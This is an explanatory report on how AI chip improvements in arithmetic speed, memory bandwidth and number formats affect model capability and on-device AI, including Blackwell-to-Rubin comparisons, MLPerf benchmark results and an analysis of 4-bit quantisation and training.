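# How Advances in AI Chips Drive Model Capability and On-Device AI

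## Background: what AI chips do and why better ones have two effects

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models use. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural engine inside a phone are all accelerators. The large chipmakers now release a new generation about once a year, and each usually does more work per second, per dollar and per unit of electricity than the last. This lets a developer with a fixed budget train a stronger model. It also makes a model of fixed strength cheaper to train and run, and in some cases lets it run on hardware that a person owns. How fast either happens depends on which property of the chip improved and what the chip is used for, so a forecast that treats a chip's "power" as one number will often be wrong.

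### Parameters, training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for calculating with them. The model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, converts them to numbers, and multiplies those by the weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (one that anyone can download and run), has 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 140 gigabytes (GB).

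Training finds the values of the parameters. Software runs text through the model, measures how far off each prediction was, and adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the error. A guide from a non-profit research group, EleutherAI's *transformer math*, gives the standard estimate of the work:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is given by C ≈ 6PD, where C is measured in FLOP (single operations on numbers with fractional parts), P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two make the prediction and four work out the corrections to the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, so C is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

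No single chip can do that in a useful time. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, a 2025 online textbook by Google DeepMind engineers, works through an example with 8,960 TPUs. Each has a peak performance of 4.59 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (FLOP/s), the figure on the maker's data sheet, which real work does not reach. At 40% of peak, the job takes about 44 days, while one chip would need nearly 1,100 years.

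Inference means running the trained model to produce output. It skips the corrections, so each token takes about two operations per parameter. It also needs much less memory than training. *All About Transformer Inference*, also from How To Scale Your Model, puts the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model at 26 GB during inference. Training the same model takes around 140 GB for the parameters and the records that guide their adjustment, plus about 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results.

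### Arithmetic speed, memory and energy

Chip makers advertise arithmetic speed, measured in FLOP/s. But a chip can only calculate with numbers it has fetched from memory, so its performance also depends on memory capacity, which is how many bytes it can hold, and bandwidth, which is how many bytes it can read per second. Data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor.

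Dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do on each byte to stay busy. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, so it needs roughly 300 operations per byte. The newer B200 needs about 280, the Belgian chip institute imec estimates in *What is your GPU waiting for?* Any job that does fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle.

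Fetching a number also takes far more energy than calculating with it. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 32-bit operation on a chip of the 7-nanometre generation. Fetching 64 bits takes 250 to 450 picojoules from HBM and about 1,300 from DDR5, the ordinary memory of servers and PCs.

### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages that place different demands on a chip. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

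Llama 3 8B, a smaller version of the 70B model, has 8 billion parameters, which fill 16 GB at 16 bits each. On a single H100, prefill for a 1,000-token prompt takes 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, or 16 milliseconds at peak speed. Reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, and the chip can do that while it calculates, so the arithmetic determines how long prefill takes.

To write one token, the chip needs only a thousandth of those operations, which take about 0.016 milliseconds. It still has to read all 16 GB of weights, which again takes 4.8 milliseconds. Bandwidth now limits the chip to about 210 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

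Suppose a new chip doubles the arithmetic speed and keeps the same memory. Prefill drops from 16 milliseconds to 8, but decode gets no faster. Arithmetic speed has also outpaced memory bandwidth in real chips. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

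Data centres get round part of the problem by batching, or reading each weight once and using it for many customers' tokens. On an H100, arithmetic becomes the limit for most of the model at a batch of about 300 tokens. Batching does not help with the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a conversation, because each customer has a separate cache and the chip rereads it for each new token. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the cache for Llama 3 8B takes about 0.5 GB at 4,000 tokens and would take 17.2 GB at 128,000, more than the weights.

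Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill and memory bandwidth usually limits decode, but there are exceptions. *SPAD* (2025) found in simulations that very short or very long prompts push prefill towards the memory limit. Large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit. A phone or laptop usually serves one person at a time, so it has little to batch, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates text.

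Reading weights from memory also takes a lot of energy during decode. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that reading a 7-billion-parameter model's 16-bit weights from phone-type memory takes 2.24 joules per token. That assumes 20 picojoules per bit, which may be high. Ma and Patterson's rough figure for the same kind of memory, 17 gigabytes per second per watt, implies about 0.8 joules. The arithmetic for that token would take around 0.02 joules, so on either estimate nearly all the energy is used to move data.

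### Number formats and quantisation

If reading bytes is the bottleneck, one remedy is to read fewer of them. A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number, and quantisation stores a model's parameters in fewer bits than were used in training. The parameters then take up less memory and can be read faster, but they are less exact.

Four bits allow only sixteen codes. *4-bit floating point FP4* (Cook, 2026) lists their values in the most common version: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Zero appears twice, so there are fifteen distinct values. Real weights rarely match these values, so the software divides a block of weights by a shared scale, rounds each result to the nearest value, and stores the codes with the scale. In the made-up block below, the largest weight is 0.60, so a scale of 0.1 maps it to 6.

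| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Nearest code | Restored weight | Restored if the block also held a weight of 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| −0.23 | −2.3 | −2 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 4.1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The restored weights are close to the originals. In the last column, one outlier forces the scale up to 1, and two of the four weights become zero. Giving each small block of weights its own scale limits this error to the block that contains the outlier. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which brings total storage to 4.5 bits per weight. Llama 3 8B would shrink from 16 GB to 4.5 GB, and the time to read it on an H100 would fall from 4.8 milliseconds to 1.3.

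The loss of quality can be small. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model from China, scored within about 1% of its 8-bit version after conversion to NVFP4. Its score fell from 85 to 84 on a broad knowledge test and rose from 89 to 91 on a mathematics test, so differences of this size are probably partly noise. The researchers work for Nvidia, and NVFP4 is Nvidia's format. Smaller models may lose more quality. Converting only the weights to four bits saves memory and bandwidth. Speeding up the arithmetic as well requires converting the intermediate values to four bits and using a chip with circuits for 4-bit multiplication.

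### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple way to connect all this to what models can do:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested in training compute. The function f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance p, a directly measurable quantity such as test accuracy. Better chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a.

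Gains from better hardware and better algorithms multiply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that hardware performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, hardware would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and algorithms by a factor of about 40. Together that is a factor of about 160, close to the observed fall.

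This example uses invented scores to show the effect of f_h alone. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training operations, and chips improve from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

| Training budget | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 60 | 70 |
| $10 million | 40 | 50 |
| $100,000 | 20 | 30 |

Every budget now buys 10 more points, which is the performance effect. A score of 60 now costs $100 million instead of $1 billion, which is the access effect. Both effects are the same change in f_h, the first measured at a fixed budget and the second at a fixed score.

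The gaps between the three investors have not changed. After a second tenfold improvement, the $10 million developer reaches 60, where the leader began, but the leader is then at 80. Capabilities spread to smaller investors, but the largest still reaches each new one first. This spread is also slow if it depends on better chips alone. The research group Epoch AI finds in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes almost six years.

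The example holds budgets constant, but leaders increase theirs each year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models, the most capable of their time, rises 3.5-fold a year. On the example's invented scale, that increase adds more than 5 points a year to the leader's score, while better chips add less than 2. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders may also keep their best algorithms secret and design their own chips, which would widen the gap further.

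### Whether the lead lasts

The gap in the table stays constant because the scale adds 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, without limit. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the gap narrows when performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute barely improves accuracy on that task, and everyone else catches up with the leaders.

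*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that something similar happens to language models in general. It compares a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows. Under the paper's central estimates, the gap in loss between the two developers' models peaks a little over three years after their budgets diverge, then shrinks. Under an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, the gap peaks after about ten years, so the timing is uncertain even if the direction is right.

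Members of the same group later narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. The gap usually persists on a measure without one, such as the length of task a model can complete. For example, a small-budget model may come to match the leader on one-hour jobs while the leader moves on to week-long jobs.

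That seems the right way to settle the dispute, and it means that a forecast of convergence or divergence is meaningless without a stated measure. Claims about the access effect are more secure because they concern a fixed level of ability. The date when a laptop will match today's best model does not depend on how far ahead the leaders are by then.

### From training costs to devices

Pilz and colleagues discuss the cost of training and what the spread of capabilities means for oversight. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't pay to train it, but is limited by the device it runs on. The model has to fit in the device's memory, and the device has to shed the heat and, when unplugged, run on its battery. Ma and Patterson note that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is not an option on mobile devices. In their rough comparison, one stack of the latest version of HBM reads 1,638 GB per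 second and draws 40 watts, while a module of low-power memory reads 51 GB per second and draws 3 watts.

Software gains can also reach users sooner than hardware gains. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only newly bought chips. For example, a more efficient small model can reach last year's phones within days of its release, but people need a new phone to get faster memory.

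A forecaster therefore has to estimate how fast arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity will each improve, per dollar and per watt, and what share of peak performance chips reach on real workloads. The performance effect also depends on how fast developers' spending grows, how much software progress reduces the compute needed for a given result, and how ability on the chosen measure rises with compute. For personal devices, the forecaster also has to estimate the size of the smallest model that reaches the chosen level, the memory, bandwidth and sustained power of the devices people own, and how often people replace them.

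## Comparing one generation of chips with the next

Nvidia's 2026 Rubin GPU has 1.6 times the peak speed of its predecessor, Blackwell, at 16 bits per number. At 4 bits, Nvidia advertises a fivefold gain. Both figures are correct under their own assumptions, but the speedup on a given job may differ from both. To estimate the real gain, a forecaster has to find which specification on the data sheet limits the job, check that both chips' figures for it rest on the same assumptions, and compare the result with benchmarks, which usually show a smaller gain.

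### The data sheets side by side

Each row below describes one chip as sold. Speeds are in petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations per second) and are "dense" figures, which assume the chip carries out every multiplication.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.021 | – | – | 16 | 0.73 | 300 |
| V100 | 2017 | 0.125 | – | – | 16 or 32 | 0.90 | 300 |
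| A100 | 2020 | 0.312 | 0.624 (integer) | 1.25 (integer) | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.989 | 1.98 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 186 | 8 | 1,200 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 288 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 | 1,800–2,300 (press reports) |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 2025 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – | 192 | 7.4 | not published |

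Rubin's speeds and memory figures come from Nvidia's specification page, which lists no power per GPU. The figures in the other rows come from the makers' data sheets. A dash means the chip has no fast circuits for that format. The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit circuits handle only whole numbers, so its figures for those formats are not strictly FLOP/s.

Chips with the same name can run at different speeds. The B200 row describes the version in Nvidia's GB200 systems, which pair two B200s with one ordinary processor. Nvidia also sells the B200 in eight-GPU servers, where it is about 10% slower and draws 1,000 watts. GB300 systems likewise pair two B300s with one ordinary processor.

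From the P100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose about 190-fold, memory bandwidth 26-fold and memory capacity 18-fold. Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory at every format, so extrapolating from it alone will overestimate gains in decode speed, which bandwidth usually limits.

Ironwood comes close to the B200 in bandwidth and in 16-bit and 8-bit performance, but has no 4-bit mode. Google links up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in one fast network, a strength that single-chip comparisons leave out. By comparison, NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, joins 72 in a GB200, GB300 or Rubin rack.

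### From Blackwell to Rubin, line by line

The next table divides Rubin's figures by those of its two predecessors. The top row is the advertised one.

| Line of the data sheet | Rubin | Gain over B200 | Gain over B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit "inference" speed (petaFLOP/s) | 50 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 4-bit dense speed | 35 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 8-bit dense speed | 17.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16-bit dense speed | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
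| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 19.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 288 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Transistors (billions) | 336 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The fivefold gain from Blackwell to Rubin compares figures based on different assumptions. Nvidia's technical article on the platform lists 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin and 10 for Blackwell, and credits the 50 to "adaptive compression" in the hardware. The specification page marks the same 50 as a sparse figure, meaning that it assumes the chip can skip part of the work. Blackwell's 10 is a dense figure, which assumes no skipping. Blackwell's sparse figure is 20, which would make the gain 2.5-fold. Nvidia gives Rubin's dense figure, 35 petaFLOP/s, as its training speed, and that is the safer number for inference too until independent tests show how often the compression helps. *Vera Rubin NVL72*, an independent engineer's analysis of the system, notes that Nvidia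 has given no official breakdown of the gain.

Comparing memory bandwidth carries a different risk, because Rubin's figure changed several times before the chip shipped. Nvidia planned 13 TB/s in March 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* reported an increase to 20.5 TB/s later that year, and Nvidia's technical article then listed up to 22 TB/s, or 2.75 times Blackwell's bandwidth. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* put early shipments closer to 20 TB/s, because memory suppliers had trouble reaching the target. Nvidia's specification page now lists 19.2 TB/s, or 2.4 times Blackwell's bandwidth, but many comparisons written in early 2026 still use 22. Nvidia's figures for NVLink bandwidth also disagree. The specification page lists 3 TB/s per GPU for Rubin and the technical article lists 3.6 TB/s, compared with 1.8 TB/s for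 Blackwell.

Llama 3 8B, the earlier example for prefill and decode, shows how these lines affect an actual job. The times below assume one user, a 1,000-token prompt and peak speed throughout.

| Job | B200 | Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill at 16 bits | 6.4 ms | 4.0 ms | 1.6 |
| Prefill at 8 bits | 3.2 ms | 0.91 ms | 3.5 |
| Decode, one token, at 16 bits | 2.0 ms | 0.83 ms | 2.4 |

The prefill gain depends on the number format, while the decode gain follows memory bandwidth. The decode gain would still be 2.4 times at 8 bits, since both chips would read half as many bytes. None of the three jobs gets a fivefold gain. A model too large for one B300 is also too large for one Rubin, since both have 288 GB of memory.

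### Errors that inflate the gain

Suppose the user in that example ran prefill at 16 bits on the B200 and at 8 bits on Rubin. The time would fall from 6.4 milliseconds to 0.91, a sevenfold gain. But switching to 8 bits on the B200 would have halved the time by itself, so the new chip accounts for a factor of 3.5 and the format for a factor of 2. The error of crediting the whole gain to the chip grows over longer periods. Rubin's advertised 4-bit throughput is 160 times the A100's 16-bit throughput, while the gain at 16 bits is about 13-fold.

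If a model works as well at 4 bits as at 16, its user gets the whole gain, including the part that comes from changing formats. But some of the credit belongs to the people who made the model tolerate 4-bit arithmetic, and nobody can keep halving the number of bits. A forecaster should therefore track the gain from changing formats separately from the gain at a fixed format.

Sparsity causes a similar error. Since the A100, Nvidia's GPUs have been able to skip zeros when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which doubles the peak figure. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern, so a developer has to force half the weights to zero and then repair the damage to quality. Few large language models work this way. Nvidia's H100 data sheet nevertheless lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, with a footnote saying that this assumes sparsity. Dividing that by the A100's dense figure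 of 312 teraFLOP/s gives a gain of 6.3 times, while using the dense figure for both chips gives 3.2 times.

Comparisons also depend on what counts as one chip. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished part, which may hold several dies. The H100 has one large die, while Blackwell and Rubin have two. From the H100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose 2.5-fold per package but less than 1.3-fold per die. In 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin rack as "NVL144", which counted dies, but later went back to "NVL72", which counts packages. The rack had 72 GPUs under both names. The specification page lists 50 petaFLOP/s for a Rubin GPU, 100 for a "superchip" of two GPUs and one ordinary processor, and 3,600 for a rack, so comparing the superchip with a single older GPU would double the apparent gain.

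Finally, chips run below their peak speed when they have to wait for memory, for data from other chips or because software schedules the work badly. New chips often start with less well-tuned software. If Blackwell reached 40% of its peak on some job and a newly released Rubin reached 30%, a 3.5-fold gain in peak speed would become about a 2.6-fold gain in actual speed (3.5 × 30 ÷ 40).

### Total processing performance

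One way to compare chips that use different formats is to multiply speed by the number of bits. US export rules call the result total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak dense speed, in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a score of about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs 1,979 trillion, which gives about the same score. Halving the bits doubles the speed, so quoting the speed for a smaller format doesn't raise the score.

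| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

On the newest chips, halving the bit length can more than double the speed, so the two changes no longer cancel out in TPP. Nvidia states that Blackwell runs 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit rate, while Blackwell Ultra runs it at three times its 8-bit rate. Rubin runs 8-bit arithmetic more than four times as fast as 16-bit. The export rules use a chip's highest TPP across formats, so they rate Rubin at 3.5 times a B200, even though it is 1.6 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. TPP is more useful for forecasting when it is calculated for the format the work will use.

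TPP also doesn't account for memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under these rules. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,400, roughly 15% of the H100's. But it has 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, both more than the H100, so it can generate text faster for a single user despite its lower TPP. TPP is a reasonable measure for large training runs and prefill, but a poor one for decode.

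### What the benchmarks show

MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, provides measured performance figures rather than peak ones. Its training tests record how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. Chipmakers and cloud companies submit their own results, so the entries show what systems can achieve with expert tuning. Others can review the results.

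Rubin's first training results appeared in version 6.1, published on November 16, 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin with the B300-based GB300 system, using the same number of GPUs for both.

| Model | Type | GPUs | Gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Language, mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | Language, mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6 |
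| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Language | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Language, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | Language, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendations | 128 | 1.4 |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.) The geometric mean speedup is about 1.6. The largest was about 1.9-fold, on DeepSeek-V3, where the time fell from 8.03 minutes to 4.14. Even that is below the gains in dense speed of 2.3-fold at 4 bits and 3.5-fold at 8 bits. *Vera Rubin NVL72* had predicted a gain of 1.5 to 2 for most work, partly because Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors. That prediction was closer than any of the advertised ratios, and a similar estimate is a sensible starting point for the next generation.

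These gains are over the B300, however. In the June 2026 round, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page, GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems of the same size. A job that sped up 1.6-fold from the original Blackwell to the B300, and again from the B300 to Rubin, would run about 2.6 times as fast overall. On its specification page, Nvidia projects a larger gain, with Rubin training a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month using a quarter of the GPUs that a GB200 system would need. A model that size depends more on communication between chips, so its gain could exceed the benchmark's, but nobody has published a measurement.

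Runs lasting a few minutes on 64 to 1,024 GPUs are much smaller and shorter than frontier training runs, which can use tens of thousands of chips for months. Larger groups of GPUs usually lose some speed to communication, but Rubin lost little. With four times as many GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 training ran almost four times as fast, at about 97% efficiency. The largest Nvidia run in the round used 10,240 GB300 GPUs, so MLPerf has not tested Rubin's efficiency at that size.

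For inference, HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a 72-GPU Rubin system was 95% faster than GB300 in the September round. It also reports that better software alone had made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times as fast since the previous round, which is as much as Rubin's typical training gain. Comparing a new chip's results with an old chip's launch results therefore credits the hardware with years of software work. It is fairer to compare current results for both chips, preferably from the same round.

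Results also depend on the size of the system. In the September round, AMD took first place on the language model DeepSeek-R1 with 512 of its MI355X GPUs, while Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 entries used 288. Comparing the speed of the GPUs themselves requires dividing each result by the number of chips.

### A tenfold result at one operating point

A much larger gain comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test of inference for AI agents. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Rubin delivered more than ten times the throughput per watt of GB300 on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. The footnote gives the settings:

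| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous queries | 48 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Time within which 90% of answers began | 2.3 s | 4.7 s |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |

Dividing tokens per second by power gives 37 per kilowatt for GB300 and 410 for Rubin, an 11-fold gain. The gain per GPU is 28-fold, far larger than the increase in any specification on the data sheet. Batching probably explains this, since the Rubin system handled 32 queries per GPU and the GB300 system handled one.

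The comparison requires at least 50 tokens per second for each user. GB300 apparently had to run almost unbatched to meet that, while Rubin could batch heavily. A customer who needs this speed would benefit from Rubin. If the requirement were lower, GB300 could batch more, and the ratio would probably shrink. Rubin's users waited about twice as long for an answer to begin. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result but not yet the Rubin result.

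A forecaster can use the tenfold figure for fast agents running on very large models, but not as a general measure of the chip. Factors of 1.4 to 2 for training and about 2 for the more conventional inference test are much better supported.

### The long-run trend

A single generation can be unusual, so a forecast also needs a longer record. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) finds that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year across the chips in Epoch AI's database. Rahman treats low-precision formats and tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once) as additional improvements. The database now covers over 180 accelerators and is free to download, so others can recalculate the trend, but it lacks figures that makers didn't publish.

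Nvidia's flagship chips have done somewhat better than 36%, but the rate depends heavily on the starting point:

| Period | 16-bit gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| P100 to Rubin, 2016–2026 | 190-fold | 69% |
| V100 to Rubin, 2017–2026 | 32-fold | 47% |
| H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 | 4-fold | 42% |
| B200 to Rubin, 2024–2026 | 1.6-fold | 26% |

The first row is high because the V100 introduced tensor cores, which made it six times as fast as the P100 in one year. That jump will not happen again at 16 bits, so 69% is a poor basis for a forecast. The last row covers a single step in which Nvidia put most of its effort into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. At 4 bits, the gain over the same step is 87% a year.

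For 16-bit speed, growth of 36% to 47% a year seems reasonable. Four years of growth from Rubin's 4 petaFLOP/s would put a 2030 flagship at about 14 to 19 petaFLOP/s. If developers do most of their training at 8 or 4 bits by then, this will understate the useful gain, but there is little speed left to gain from moving to smaller formats. The trend also describes speed per chip, and chips have become larger, more expensive and more power-intensive, so speed per dollar and per watt need separate estimates.

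### How far Rubin had got by December 2026

A new chip affects what developers can do only once they have it in quantity. Nvidia confirmed in its results of November 17, 2026 that Rubin racks had shipped. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, which ended on October 25 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). This was nearly a fifth of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in over the quarter, so most of that business's sales were still of other products.

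Deliveries then grew quickly. On December 1, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to the Korean outlet iNews24 (Park, 2026). Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so Nvidia was shipping at least 72,000 GPUs a month. This was its fastest production ramp so far.

Analysts often convert such numbers into "H100 equivalents", and the result also depends on the number format. 72,000 Rubin GPUs match the peak speed of about 290,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 640,000 at 8 bits. Changing the format used for the conversion can therefore more than double an estimate of the world's computing capacity, even if the installed chips stay the same.

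## Finding where the gains came from and how long they can last

Some sources of past gains in AI chips run out, so forecasters who extend a trend are often wrong to assume that the same sources will keep producing gains. Before projecting a gain, it helps to split it into its sources and estimate how much more each can contribute.

### A thousandfold gain in four factors

The best-known breakdown of the gains comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) charts single-chip inference speed from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the 2012 K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the chart to the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

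| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Log share | K20X to B200 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Two dies per package | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | | 4,800 | |
| Gain on the chart | 1,015 | | 5,076 | |

A factor's log share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the whole gain. Ordinary percentages don't work here because the factors multiply. Number formats account for a factor of 16 in the 1,000-fold gain up to the H100, so their log share is ln 16 ÷ ln 1,000, or 40%.

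The products match the chart, but that doesn't prove each factor is right, since the estimate for any one factor could include gains the others don't explain. The endpoints also aren't directly comparable, because the K20X figure counts 32-bit operations, while the H100 figure counts 8-bit operations and assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the gain is a factor of 500. Dally puts the energy-efficiency gain up to the B200 at a factor of 1,250, which implies that about a factor of four came from chips drawing more power.

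### Number formats

A circuit multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In measurements that Dally reproduces for an older 45-nanometre process, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. Using a quarter of the bits therefore cuts the energy by a factor of almost 16, the same as Dally's figure for the gain from number formats up to the H100. The step to 4 bits added only another factor of 2, because the B200 runs 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit rate.

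Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more remain before a number is a single bit. Dally expects chips to use "quite a bit less than four bits", but he also expects this step to be harder than the earlier ones, according to a transcript of a talk in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

Models can already be trained mostly at 4 bits. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a recipe that keeps about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, in a more precise format. The recipe spreads outliers over neighbouring values, so that one large number doesn't cause the smaller ones in its block to be rounded to zero. It also rounds some values up or down at random, so that the errors average out. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues tested refinements of this recipe in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), and *Nemotron 3 Ultra*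 (2026) describes how the recipe was used to train a far larger model.

| Work | Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss from 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end (against 8-bit) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% (against 16-bit) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% (against 16-bit) |
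| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, mixture of experts | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average (against short 16-bit branches) |

These gaps barely affect test scores. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on a broad knowledge test, against 62.62% for the 8-bit version, but about three points lower on coding. The figure for the largest model is the least certain because Nvidia never trained a full 16-bit version. Instead, it switched to 16 bits at three points in the run, trained for 74 billion tokens and compared the loss. Each branch started from weights produced by 4-bit training, so a full 16-bit run might have done better.

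The 15% is hard to remove. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits for every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short experiment that shows no loss from a new format is weak evidence that a longer run would show none.

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that part of the loss never goes away. They illustrate this with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25, on a chip that can store only whole numbers, so the best available value is 0. Training adjusts a more exact copy of the weight, and the rounded value keeps cycling through 1, 0, 0, 0. As a result, the average error stays above the lowest achievable error however long training lasts.

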